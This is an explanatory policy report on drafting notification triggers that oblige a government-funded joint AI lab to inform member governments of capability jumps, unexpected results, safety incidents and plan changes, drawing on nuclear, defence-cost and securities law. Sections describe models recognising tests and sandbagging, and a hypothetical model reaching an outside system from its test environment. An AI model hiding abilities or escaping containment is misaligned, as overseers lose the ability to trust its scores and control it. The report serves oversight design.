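# Designing notification triggers that oblige a joint AI lab to inform its member governments

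## What a notification trigger is and why a joint AI lab would need one

A joint AI lab is an artificial intelligence laboratory that several governments fund and oversee. The member governments form a council, which approves the lab's plans and makes the largest decisions. The lab's management, made up of the director and senior staff, runs it day to day. A notification trigger is a rule that obliges the lab to inform its member governments when a stated event occurs, for example if a model turns out to be far more capable than the lab had forecast or gets out of the computer system in which staff were testing it.

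A joint AI lab is usually compared to CERN, the European particle physics organisation founded in 1954. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes CERN as both an international institution and a laboratory, funded by 23 member states. AI has no working equivalent yet, but one is being set up. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a release from the French presidency. The lab will work on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI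 and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

No joint lab has a record of reporting to its members, so the evidence on triggers has to come mostly from national AI law and from older fields such as nuclear safety and drug trials. In those fields, a company often reports to a single regulator rather than to several governments, so each comparison applies only partly.

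### What the proposals provide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out an early design for a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. Scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison among the possible penalties. Staff would vet research before sharing it with outside researchers, even those from member countries. The reason for the secrecy is that a leaked method for getting more ability out of small models could make the largest ones much more dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues also want the means to abort training when signs of dangerous capabilities appear, but they propose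 no rule on who would tell the member governments about those signs.

A more recent plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a project that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches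 on the data centres.

MacAskill's draft treaty contains no duty to inform members of events at the lab, which weakens the powers it grants. A kill switch is of little use to a government that does not know there is anything to stop. A vote on deployment comes after training, when some of the dangers may already have arisen. Members would also be far removed from the work, because the project would contract development out to one or more companies, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the United States as making the day-to-day decisions. MacAskill presents all this as tentative, and in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The same notes distinguish such a project from an "IAEA for AI", a standards agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy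 Agency. An inspectorate exists to gather information about other people's work, whereas the members of a joint lab own it and may wrongly assume that ownership keeps them informed.

Of these designs, the one from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most provisions for keeping governments informed. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a board of political representatives from the member countries. The lab's leadership would send it quarterly reports, and two boards of independent experts would advise it and carry out audits. The political board would not control day-to-day operations, because Petropoulos and colleagues fear that governments involved in running the lab would steer money to their own industries. They also propose "predefined triggers", but crossing one would change how the lab governs itself, for example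 by adding security clearances. Their governance chapter has no rule that obliges management to report a particular event between quarterly reports, so something that happened the day after one report could go unreported for three months.

### Why governments cannot rely on asking

Governments that own a lab can question it whenever they like, but they also need it to volunteer information because its staff see results first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes this point about a project that the US government alone would run. It applies equally to eight governments, since it depends only on who works with the models. Governments also cannot wait for outward signs, because harm can arise during training or internal use, long before any release. New abilities sometimes surprise even the developers, and future progress may come in sudden steps.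 Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, at set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability.

A government cannot ask about an event it has not heard of. It can ask a standing question, such as whether anything important has happened, but that is already a notification rule, and a badly drafted one, because it leaves management to decide what counts as important and how soon to answer.

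Relying on members to ask the lab for information would also serve some of them better than others. The host country, the largest funder or a government whose nationals hold senior posts may pick up news in conversation. A small member on another continent probably will not, so it would benefit most from a written duty to notify.

National law does not close the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. They include Canada, which would be a founding member in MacAskill's plan, and Switzerland. Both are among the likely first members of the Centre for Future Generations' lab. Where reporting duties exist, each actor reports only on what it controls. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules for frontier developers, which METR,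 an organisation that measures what AI models can do, summarises for lab staff. But a duty to report to one's own regulator does not require a lab to tell seven other governments. A lab created by treaty may also have immunity from national law, as many international organisations do.

### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose the lab's founding agreement said: "When a model's measured ability exceeds the filed forecast by 50%, the head of testing shall report the figure, its uncertainty and the lab's next steps to every member government within 72 hours of the first result." This sentence has the six parts a trigger needs. The event is a model exceeding its forecast ability, and the threshold is 50% above the forecast. The head of testing decides whether a result meets the threshold. The deadline is 72 hours after the first result, the recipients are all the member governments, and the contents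 are the figure, its uncertainty and the lab's next steps.

Changing any one of these can change what governments learn. The threshold determines how much warning they get, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse would set the level for reporting a capability well below the level at which the project has to pause. If the director decides whether to report, instead of the head of testing, the decision rests with someone who may have more to lose from a report. The decision can also be split. According to a 1979 overview, any official could write a message for CRITIC, the US government's channel for urgent intelligence, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its final destination.

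A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point as well as a length. If the clock starts when management confirms a result, rather than when the result first appears, a 72-hour deadline could leave governments uninformed for several weeks because confirmation may take that long. Messages can travel quickly once people know they are urgent. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified report from the US Central Intelligence Agency, according to which CRITIC, in its first year, cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. This is weaker evidence about how quickly an AI lab could report, since its staff may spend days working out whether a strange result means anything.

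A report that goes to all members will probably contain less detail than one that goes to a few officials with security clearance, and a report due within hours will contain less than one due within a month. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a single-country project, can simply list its leadership, internal auditors and risk monitoring team as recipients, but the members of a joint lab may not trust one another with the same details.

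### Four kinds of event

The events that member governments would want to hear about fall into four kinds:

- A capability jump is a model's ability rising faster or further than the lab had forecast.
- An unexpected result is a test result that contradicts what the lab had told governments to expect.
- A safety incident is an event in which a model, or a failure of the lab's precautions, caused harm or broke a limit set for it. An event that could have become one but did not is a near miss.
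- A plan change is a departure from the schedule, budget, training plan or precautions that the council approved.

Jumps, unexpected results and plan changes have to be measured against a baseline, either a filed forecast or an approved plan. Without a forecast on file, no one can show that a high score was unexpected. A trigger for any of these three must therefore also require the lab to write down its expectations in advance and file them with the council.

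Honest forecasts can go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that the software engineering predictions they had made for the year on 14 January seemed much too conservative a month later. This is one forecaster in one field, but METR specializes in measuring such progress. A joint lab's forecasters may do no better, in which case the council would regularly have to discuss capability jumps.

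### An invented week at a joint lab

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes people with the right skills. For example, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take those people two hours. The hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish much faster.

The measure has known limits. METR, which developed it, built its tasks around software engineering and research, so the figure does not cover every kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Estimates for the strongest models are also uncertain because even METR's updated set has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do (METR, 2026).

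The following lab, with eight member governments, is invented, and so is everything that happens there. In a single week:

1. A new model's time horizon measures 60 hours, against a filed forecast of 30. The uncertainty range runs from 30 to 120 hours.
2. A safety test gives a result that staff cannot explain.
3. A model under test reaches an outside computer system and does no damage.
4. Management moves a six-week safety review from before the next training run to after it.

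Most governments would probably want to know about all four, but whether they have a right to know depends on the drafting. In particular, the rule has to specify which figure in a measurement counts. Under the sample rule above, the threshold is 45 hours, one and a half times the 30-hour forecast, so the best estimate of 60 hours exceeds it. But if the rule required the whole uncertainty range to exceed 45 hours, the lab would not have to notify them, because the range runs from 30 to 120 hours.

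The unexplained test result is harder to classify. Under the definition above, a result is unexpected when it contradicts what the lab told governments, and the lab may have told them nothing about this test. In that case, the result would not be reportable, even if the lab's staff could not explain it.

If the lab's rules confined the model to the test environment, the model broke them by reaching an outside system, and this is a safety incident even though nobody was harmed. If the lab had no such rule, the same conduct is at most a near miss, and a trigger that covers only incidents would not require the lab to report it.

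Moving the safety review may be the most urgent of the four events to report, though it looks the most routine. If the council approved "a six-week safety review", management can argue that the review will still happen, but if the council approved a review before the next training run, moving it until after the run is a plan change. Unlike the other events, this one starts with management's own decision, so management does not have to discover anything. The clock should start when management decides, and the report should be due before anyone acts on the decision, because once the run has begun it is too late for the council to insist on the original order.

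There are four main views on how to write such rules. Supporters of fixed triggers want named events and numbers that leave as little as possible to judgement. Supporters of a materiality test would have management report whatever would matter to a reasonable recipient, as securities law requires of companies. A combined approach keeps the fixed list and adds a general clause for important events missing from it. Sceptics of triggers would rely on scheduled reports and on observers who work inside the lab. The four groups disagree about whether written definitions cover the events that happen, how easily staff can interpret a definition to exclude an event, whether penalties or legal protection produce better reports, and how much each government should be told.

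## The case for fixed triggers: listed events and numerical thresholds

Supporters of fixed triggers are concerned about the times when management least wants to report. Suppose a model has scored well above its forecast just before the council votes on the next training run, and the director expects the news to delay it. If the rule covers "important" results, the director can decide in good faith that the score is probably a fluke and that a report can wait for a repeat test. With a numerical threshold, the head of testing only has to check whether the score crosses it.

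With a fixed trigger, staff also know in advance which events they must report, so they can prepare the forms, put someone on call and practise. An auditor can later check for missed reports by comparing the log of test results with the register of reports, without having to work out what anyone believed at the time. Even US securities law, the usual model for a materiality test, includes a fixed list of reportable events in Form 8-K.

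### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Fixed triggers are what lawyers call rules, and a materiality test is what they call a standard. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule because drivers know its content before they set out, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, since someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, since everyone who wants to comply, and whoever judges the case later, has to work out what they require. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often. For example, if a fixed list took 300 more working days to draft than a general test, but saved half a day each time staff decided whether to report, it would make up the extra drafting time after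 600 decisions.

An AI lab could reach that number quickly, because it must decide whether to report each test result, including the many it ends up not reporting. The argument is much weaker for rare and strange events, because drafters could spend months on definitions that are never used and still not cover the accident that occurs. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports fixed triggers for test scores, budgets and schedules more than for safety incidents.

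Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards when they can easily find out what the rules require. When rules catch too much or too little, he argues, the cause is often that they are too simple, and a law can be simple or detailed whether its content is settled before or after people act. Drafters can therefore add exceptions to a fixed trigger and still make clear to staff exactly what it covers.

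Another argument for rules applies when only one party is regulated. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who must decide how much capital banks should hold without knowing what compliance would cost them. Under a standard, the regulator sets the requirement after seeing what the banks do. A lone bank can influence that decision, whereas one of many small banks cannot. If later changes are expensive, the lone bank starts with little capital, expecting that the regulator will not think it worthwhile to force an increase. A rule set in advance removes that opportunity.

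A joint lab resembles the lone bank because it is the only body its council oversees. If the council accepts sparse reports from management in the first year, "important" will come to mean whatever management chose to report. The comparison is loose because Kotowski and colleagues model levels of care rather than disclosure. They also assume perfect enforcement, so their result does not cover staff who exploit a rule's wording. And they find that standards do relatively better when the regulator is very unsure what to require, as a council overseeing frontier AI would be.

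### A calendar, a compute step and a list of abilities

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most developed proposal for fixed triggers inside an AI project. It combines regular reports, which could be quarterly, with reports triggered by set increases in effective compute and by listed abilities. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a run with a method twice as efficient counts double.

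Hastings-Woodhouse points to company safety frameworks as they stood in 2025 for examples of how large the compute step could be. OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would produce nine reports with OpenAI's step, four with Anthropic's and three with Google DeepMind's.

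Each part of this duty covers cases the others could miss. The quarterly report is due even if nobody has noticed anything. The compute step triggers a report before anyone has grown used to the larger model, and the list of abilities triggers one if a model suddenly gains a listed ability between the other reports. But if a model acquires an unlisted ability without much increase in effective compute, governments may have to wait for the next quarterly report to learn of it.

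Hastings-Woodhouse wants the list to name exact abilities and the tests that detect them, and found no existing document that did so. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in force until January 2025, required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations and to disclose their safety findings, but it did not require them to run particular tests or report particular abilities. Among the company frameworks, only xAI's named its benchmarks, and it left out the scores that would prompt action. Until researchers can do better, Hastings-Woodhouse would set reporting thresholds very conservatively.

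Under this US plan, technical teams report to project leaders who include executive branch officials, so the government hears directly. In a joint lab, management would have to pass the news on to several member governments. A joint lab that copied the plan unchanged could therefore follow it fully and still leave its council uninformed.

### How nuclear operators report

Fixed lists have a long record in nuclear power. In February 1980, less than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reactor operators to report 12 types of significant event within one hour. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a study of planned changes to the system, describes three later rounds of amendments. These separated emergencies from other events and sorted the latter into groups with deadlines of one, four and eight hours.

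Under the US regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, 10 CFR 50.72), operators must currently report an emergency within an hour of declaring it. The table gives some of the other events the regulation lists, with invented equivalents for a joint lab.

| Deadline | Event at a reactor | Possible equivalent at a joint lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Operators depart from the plant's technical specifications to protect the public in an emergency | Staff override a safety limit to contain a model |
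| 4 hours | The specifications require a shutdown | A safety limit requires staff to stop a training run |
| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have | Automatic controls cut off a model, or should have |
| 8 hours | Operators discover a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working | Staff discover that a monitoring tool was not recording |
| 8 hours | The plant loses a major part of its emergency communications | The lab loses its alert channel to governments |

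Several of these events are hard to dispute. For example, instruments record whether the cooling system discharged. The list also covers near misses, through the words "should have" and "could have". It exempts safety systems that start up as part of a planned test, which is the kind of exception Kaplow's analysis allows for. Operators must also report listed events that they discover up to three years after the fact.

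The deadlines are short because the first report can contain little detail. Operators telephone the NRC and then keep it informed as the event unfolds, including about "plant behavior that is not understood". The companion rule in eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Operators sometimes report on time and retract the report once they know more. The NRC calculated that extending the deadlines to avoid some of these retractions would save only marginal resources. Staff at a joint lab could likewise report a strange result within hours, before they understand it, and withdraw the report later with little extra work.

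Operators must still use some judgement, for example in deciding whether a plant is "seriously degraded", another condition on the eight-hour list. The NRC could write such a precise list because engineers know what each safety system in a reactor is for, whereas AI researchers have no comparable account of how a model might fail.

Long lists of triggers also produce reports that nobody needs. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (NRC, 2000) cut back reports on events "of little or no safety significance". In 2018 a petitioner asked the NRC to end all non-emergency notifications. Of the 16 public comments, 11 supported the petition, all from reactor operators and their industry body. The NRC's draft would remove only six requirements, including the one to report faults that could have disabled a safety system. The NRC considers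 these reports unimportant to safety, not urgent or available through other channels. In September 2026 it proposed a wider overhaul of reactor regulation that also updates non-emergency reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

The NRC estimated that its draft would save a net of only $8.1 million over 1,431 reactor-years of operation, or about $5,700 per reactor per year. That estimate leaves out the attention that trivial reports take from serious ones, which may matter more to a council with a small staff. Still, savings this small suggest that a joint lab could begin with a long list of reportable events and shorten it with experience, as the NRC has done since 1980.

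### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is one of the easiest things for a lab to count in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, belongs to a class with stricter duties. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power early, so the notice can arrive before the model exists, whereas a test score requires a model to test. Developers may argue in the notice that their model does not belong in the stricter class, but they must still notify the Commission.

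The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between them keeps changing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 a year later at the slow end, and less than 2 × 10^23 at the fast end. Either way, an equally able model would fall below the threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

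Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes about thresholds above which governments would ban training. A notification threshold is easier to keep up to date, because lowering it means some paperwork for the lab but does not stop its work. Barnett also worries that developers could split a training run across many small sites. This matters less for a joint lab, since its council can require one total for everything the lab does.

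Nearly every large run at a frontier joint lab would exceed the European threshold, so governments would learn very little from each notice. Hastings-Woodhouse's steps avoid this by measuring growth in effective compute since the last report, but estimates of effective compute vary widely. If methods improve threefold in a year, that alone adds one complete doubling of effective compute. If they improve sixtyfold, it adds five. With a report due at each doubling, the lab would owe one report or five for the same year's research, depending on which estimate it used. Raw compute is easy to audit, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as methods improve. Adjusting for those improvements keeps the threshold current but relies on the lab's own judgement, so the lab could file both figures, with the adjustment method fixed in advance.

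### Measuring a capability jump

A trigger for capability jumps can measure ability directly. The simplest version uses a percentage, like the 50% in the earlier sample rule. A council may find it more useful to know how many months early an ability has arrived, because the council has lost that much time to prepare.

If a measure of ability doubles every *d* months, the conversion is:

months early = *d* × log₂(measured ÷ forecast)

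The logarithm counts the doublings between the forecast and the result, and multiplying by *d* converts them to months. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The invented lab forecast 30 hours and measured 60, which is one doubling, so the model is about 3.6 months early.

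Suppose the council wants to be notified of any model that is at least three months ahead of schedule. The threshold ratio is 2 to the power of 3 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.78, so the threshold is about 53 hours. The central estimate of 60 hours exceeds it, but the uncertainty range runs from 30 hours, which is exactly on schedule, to 120 hours, which is 7.2 months early. A rule that refers only to "the measured time horizon" lets management pick the lower bound and not notify the council.

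The rule could use a probability threshold instead. If the range is a 95% confidence interval and errors are symmetrical when counted in doublings, there is about a 63% chance that the true figure is above 53 hours. That would be enough to trigger a rule that required a report when a three-month jump was more likely than not. Assuming equally wide uncertainty, a rule that required 90% confidence would not apply until the central estimate reached about 84 hours, which could mean waiting for another model.

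The doubling time also has to be fixed. If staff argued that the trend had sped up to a doubling every three months, the threshold would rise from 53 hours to 60, and the hypothetical model would only just reach it. Staff also choose which tasks to include, how many attempts the model gets and how much effort to put into getting its best performance. Each choice can move a result above or below the threshold, though none of them looks like a decision about whether to inform governments.

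Supporters of fixed triggers can reply that the lab should make these choices in advance and file them with the forecast. For a notification rule, the central estimate seems the best default, because a false alarm leads only to a short report, while a missed jump may deprive governments of months of preparation. The trigger stops working once models become too capable for the tests to measure further gains. The tests then have to be replaced, and the old forecast may not apply to the new ones. The council should approve any replacement, and the lab should run both the old and new tests on at least one model.

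The same arithmetic can size the buffer that Hastings-Woodhouse wants between reporting an ability and pausing the work. Suppose the council would stop work at a time horizon of 100 hours and needs two months to meet and decide. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.47 in two months, so the reporting threshold should be no higher than 68 hours. This assumes steady growth. If one training run takes a model from 50 hours to 110, the model crosses both thresholds on the same day and the council gets no advance warning.

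### Plan changes and the cost of US weapons

For plan changes, the closest precedent is the Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress made permanent in 1982. It requires the US Defense Department to tell Congress when a major weapons programme becomes much more expensive. The people running a weapons programme, like those running a joint lab, learn of trouble first and have reasons to hope it will pass.

The law uses two measures of cost per unit. One divides the whole cost of a programme, including development, by the number of units, and the other divides only the cost of buying the units. A rise of at least 15% over the baseline is a "significant" breach, and one of at least 25% is "critical". A programme manager with reasonable cause to believe that costs have crossed a threshold must report this at once, without waiting for the next quarterly report. If the head of the military service agrees,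 Congress must receive notice within 45 days. After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must review the programme. Since 2009 the presumption has been that it will end unless the Secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do the job.

For more than 20 years the percentages applied only to the current baseline, which the department could reset. If a programme's unit cost rose by 14% from $100 million, the department could approve a new baseline of $114 million. It could reset the baseline again after another 14% rise, to about $130 million. A third 14% rise would bring the unit cost to about $148 million, and Congress would have received no notice of a breach.

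Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006 by adding the original baseline as a second reference point. A rise of 30% over the original estimate now counted as significant and a rise of 50% as critical, no matter how often the department had reset the current baseline. In the example, the third increase puts the cost 48% above the original estimate, so the department would have to notify Congress of a significant breach.

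A joint lab could avoid a capability trigger in the same way without intending to. Forecasters should update their forecasts, but if each new model arrives two months ahead of the latest forecast, a three-month trigger never applies. After three such models, the lab could be six months ahead of the forecast it first gave governments. The same remedy would work here, which is to keep the first forecast on file and add a looser threshold, perhaps six months, measured against it.

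Nunn-McCurdy also shows that a first notice can be useful even if it is inaccurate. In January 2024 the US Air Force told Congress that its new Sentinel nuclear missile had a critical breach, with unit costs up by at least 37%. By July, a full review put the programme's total cost 81% above the 2020 estimate. If the Air Force had been allowed to wait for the final number, Congress would have learned of the problem six months later. The Defense Department then certified the programme and continued it, so the notice gave Congress information and a formal review but did not end the programme.

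The comparison is limited because cost is easier to measure than safety, and the thresholds apply only to changes that affect the cost per unit. A programme can drop or move a test without affecting either figure.

### Models that recognise a test

The most serious objection specific to AI is that a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it is being measured, so its score may not show what it can do. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that models can tell testing from ordinary use and may deliberately do worse on tests of ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

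Models have since come to recognise tests more commonly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the finding does not show that the model changed its behaviour as a result or hid any ability.

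When a trigger depends on scores, most of its errors are missed notifications. A model that deliberately underperforms scores below the threshold, so governments are not notified. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested produces no unexpected result to report. The rule then does harm, because the council may take the lack of a report as reassurance.

Supporters of fixed triggers can answer that many of them do not depend on the model's cooperation. A model cannot reduce the number of operations used to train it, postpone the quarterly report, or influence whether management moves a safety review. Logs of network connections are harder to distort than test scores, provided the model cannot alter them. These triggers would matter more as test scores became less reliable.

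Another answer is to require the lab to report signs of a problem. These could include any large gap between a model's test scores and its performance in the lab's daily work. They could also include a rise in how often a model mentions being tested. However, a fixed percentage would be of little use if the normal figure were already 96%, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Staff can also briefly train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test, which sometimes brings out ability that the model was not showing. The lab could then report the higher of the scores from before and after this training.

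None of these fully fixes a score-based trigger. But the materiality test is also vulnerable, since a director who relies on a misleading score will misjudge its importance. Judgement has a narrower advantage, which is that someone who distrusts a low score can report the suspicion. A numerical threshold does not cover such suspicions unless the drafters provided for them.

### The four events under fixed triggers

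In the hypothetical week, the lab would have to report the capability jump under both the 50% trigger and the three-month trigger, as long as the rule says to use the central estimate.

The model that reached an outside computer system is an easier case. A suitable trigger would cover any connection from the test environment to an address not on an approved list. Instruments can record such a connection, as they can the discharge of a reactor's cooling system, and nobody has to decide whether it caused harm or whether it was an incident or a near miss. The lab could send the first report within hours and the explanation later.

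A percentage threshold like Nunn-McCurdy's would miss the change to the safety review, because the review still takes six weeks and costs the same. The list therefore needs a separate item for any change in the order of the steps that the council approved. This item is simple to write and audit, but it would also produce reports about many harmless changes.

An unexplained safety test result is the hardest event to catch. The lab could be required to file an expected range for every safety test and report any result outside it, but staff may be puzzled by a result inside the range or by something the test was not designed to measure. The nuclear rule requires operators to report behaviour they do not understand, but only after some other event has led to a notification, so it would not help by itself. A joint lab could make this duty a separate trigger, for example by requiring a report on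 any safety test result that staff cannot explain within seven days. The deadline would be fixed, but staff would still have to judge what counts as an explanation, and a team under pressure could accept a weak one.

With these additions, a fixed list could cover all four events. But such a list is easy to write after seeing the events, and the drafters of a founding agreement would have to write theirs years beforehand.

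## The case for management's judgement: the materiality test in securities law

Supporters of a materiality test first argue that the drafters of a list cannot foresee every event that will matter. A joint lab's founding agreement may be ten years old when a model does something that nobody imagined when the governments signed it. Management would know of the event within hours and would be better placed than anyone to judge whether it mattered. A duty to report whatever is important would cover such an event.

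Judgement can also combine facts that a list treats separately. Suppose a model scores 40% above its forecast, but the list requires a report only at 50%. In the same week, a monitoring tool stops recording for an hour, less than the list's minimum, and a tester begins to suspect that the model is underperforming on purpose. No item on the list applies, but most governments would want to hear about the three facts together.

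Securities law has the longest experience with this kind of duty. Shareholders own a public company but do not run it, so its managers learn of trouble first, much as they would in a joint lab.

### What makes a fact material

The American test comes from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and nominated five of its ten directors. TSC's board then proposed to sell all of the company's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement asking them to approve the deal. A shareholder sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about National's control and about the price. Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important in deciding how to vote. It is enough that the fact would have significantly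 altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed the vote.

This case resembles a joint lab's situation more than most securities cases do, because it concerns a vote. A council deciding whether to approve a training run depends on what management tells it, as TSC's shareholders did.

The lower court's broader test covered every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, since managers afraid of being sued could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". But it also held that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the shareholders, because management controls what the statement contains. A joint lab's management would similarly control what its notifications contain.

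Whether an omitted fact is material depends partly on what the recipients already know. The statement to TSC's shareholders disclosed National's stake and its five nominees but did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. Given those disclosures, the Court would not rule that the missing fact was plainly material. It added that leaving out the stake and the nominees would have been misleading as a matter of law. Management at a joint lab would therefore have to keep track of what it had already told each government, because a fact that adds little to what one government knows may be new to another.

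The test gives managers little certainty in advance. Under *TSC*, a judge can settle materiality without a trial only if reasonable people could not disagree about it. A joint lab's director would face the same uncertainty and would not have decades of court decisions to consult.

### Events that may never happen

Many of the facts that would worry governments are uncertain, such as whether a model is hiding an ability. The US Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold their shares earlier sued.

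The company wanted a fixed rule under which merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected this, reasoning that any single event used as the dividing line must cover either too much or too little. It held that materiality depends on the probability that the event will happen and its magnitude if it does. Signs of probability include board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. Because being bought is the largest event that can happen to a small company, talks can be material even when most such talks fail.

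One argument for Basic's rule was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting a lower court, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". Management at an AI lab could similarly argue that a preliminary test result would mislead governments, but governments, too, can understand a report marked "unconfirmed".

In *Basic*, the company had made false statements, and the Court noted that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. The materiality test identifies which facts are important, but it does not oblige anyone to disclose them. A joint lab that copied only the definition of materiality would have no notification trigger, so it would also need a duty to report and a deadline for doing so.

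### How one probability can reverse the duty

The Court gave no formula for combining probability and magnitude, and cited an advisory committee's warning against writing one. Still, simple arithmetic shows how much depends on management's estimate.

In the hypothetical week from the earlier sections, staff get a safety test result they cannot explain. Suppose that one possible explanation is a hidden ability that could cause $50 billion of harm in the member states. Suppose also that the governments would want to know about any risk with an expected loss above $100 million. Multiplying probability by magnitude gives:

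- at a probability of 1%, an expected loss of $500 million, so the lab must report
- at a probability of 0.1%, an expected loss of $50 million, so it need not

The duty begins at a probability of 0.2%. The test result is the same in both cases, and only management's opinion of it differs.

It would be hard to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Staff can measure how often a model fails a test by running the test repeatedly. About 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 would show that it was below 0.1%. But whether this particular model is hiding something is a single fact, and repeating a test that the model can recognise may reveal nothing about it. Two honest experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, so a director who wanted to avoid a report could rely on the lower one without lying.

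The lab could reduce this problem by having several named staff write down their estimates separately, before anyone discusses whether to report, and using the highest one. This would produce more false alarms, but it would also give auditors a record of what people believed at the time, which a single decision by the director does not.

### How Form 8-K works

Since materiality alone does not oblige a company to speak, US law adds specific duties. Form 8-K is the notice that public companies file when something significant happens between their regular reports. *TSC*'s definition of importance runs through the form, but much of it is a list:

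1. The company checks whether an event matches one of the form's numbered items.
2. If the item names a fixed event, the company usually has four business days from that event.
3. If the item depends on a conclusion, such as a finding that an asset has lost much of its value, the four days run from the conclusion.
4. The company files the notice publicly. For some items it must add missing information later.

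The current deadline dates from 2004, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date*. The rule also added eight items to Form 8-K and moved two more there from companies' periodic reports. Companies cannot extend the deadline by filing a notice of late filing, as FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* explains.

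| Item | What starts the four business days | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.03 | The company amends its articles or bylaws | Almost none |
| 5.02 | A director or senior executive resigns, for example | Little |
| 1.01 | The company signs a material agreement outside its ordinary business | Whether the agreement is material |
| 2.06 | The company concludes that it must record a material loss in an asset's value | Whether there is a loss, and how large |
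| 1.05 | The company determines that a cyber incident is material | Whether the incident matters to investors |
| 8.01 | Nothing, because filing is voluntary | Whether to file at all |

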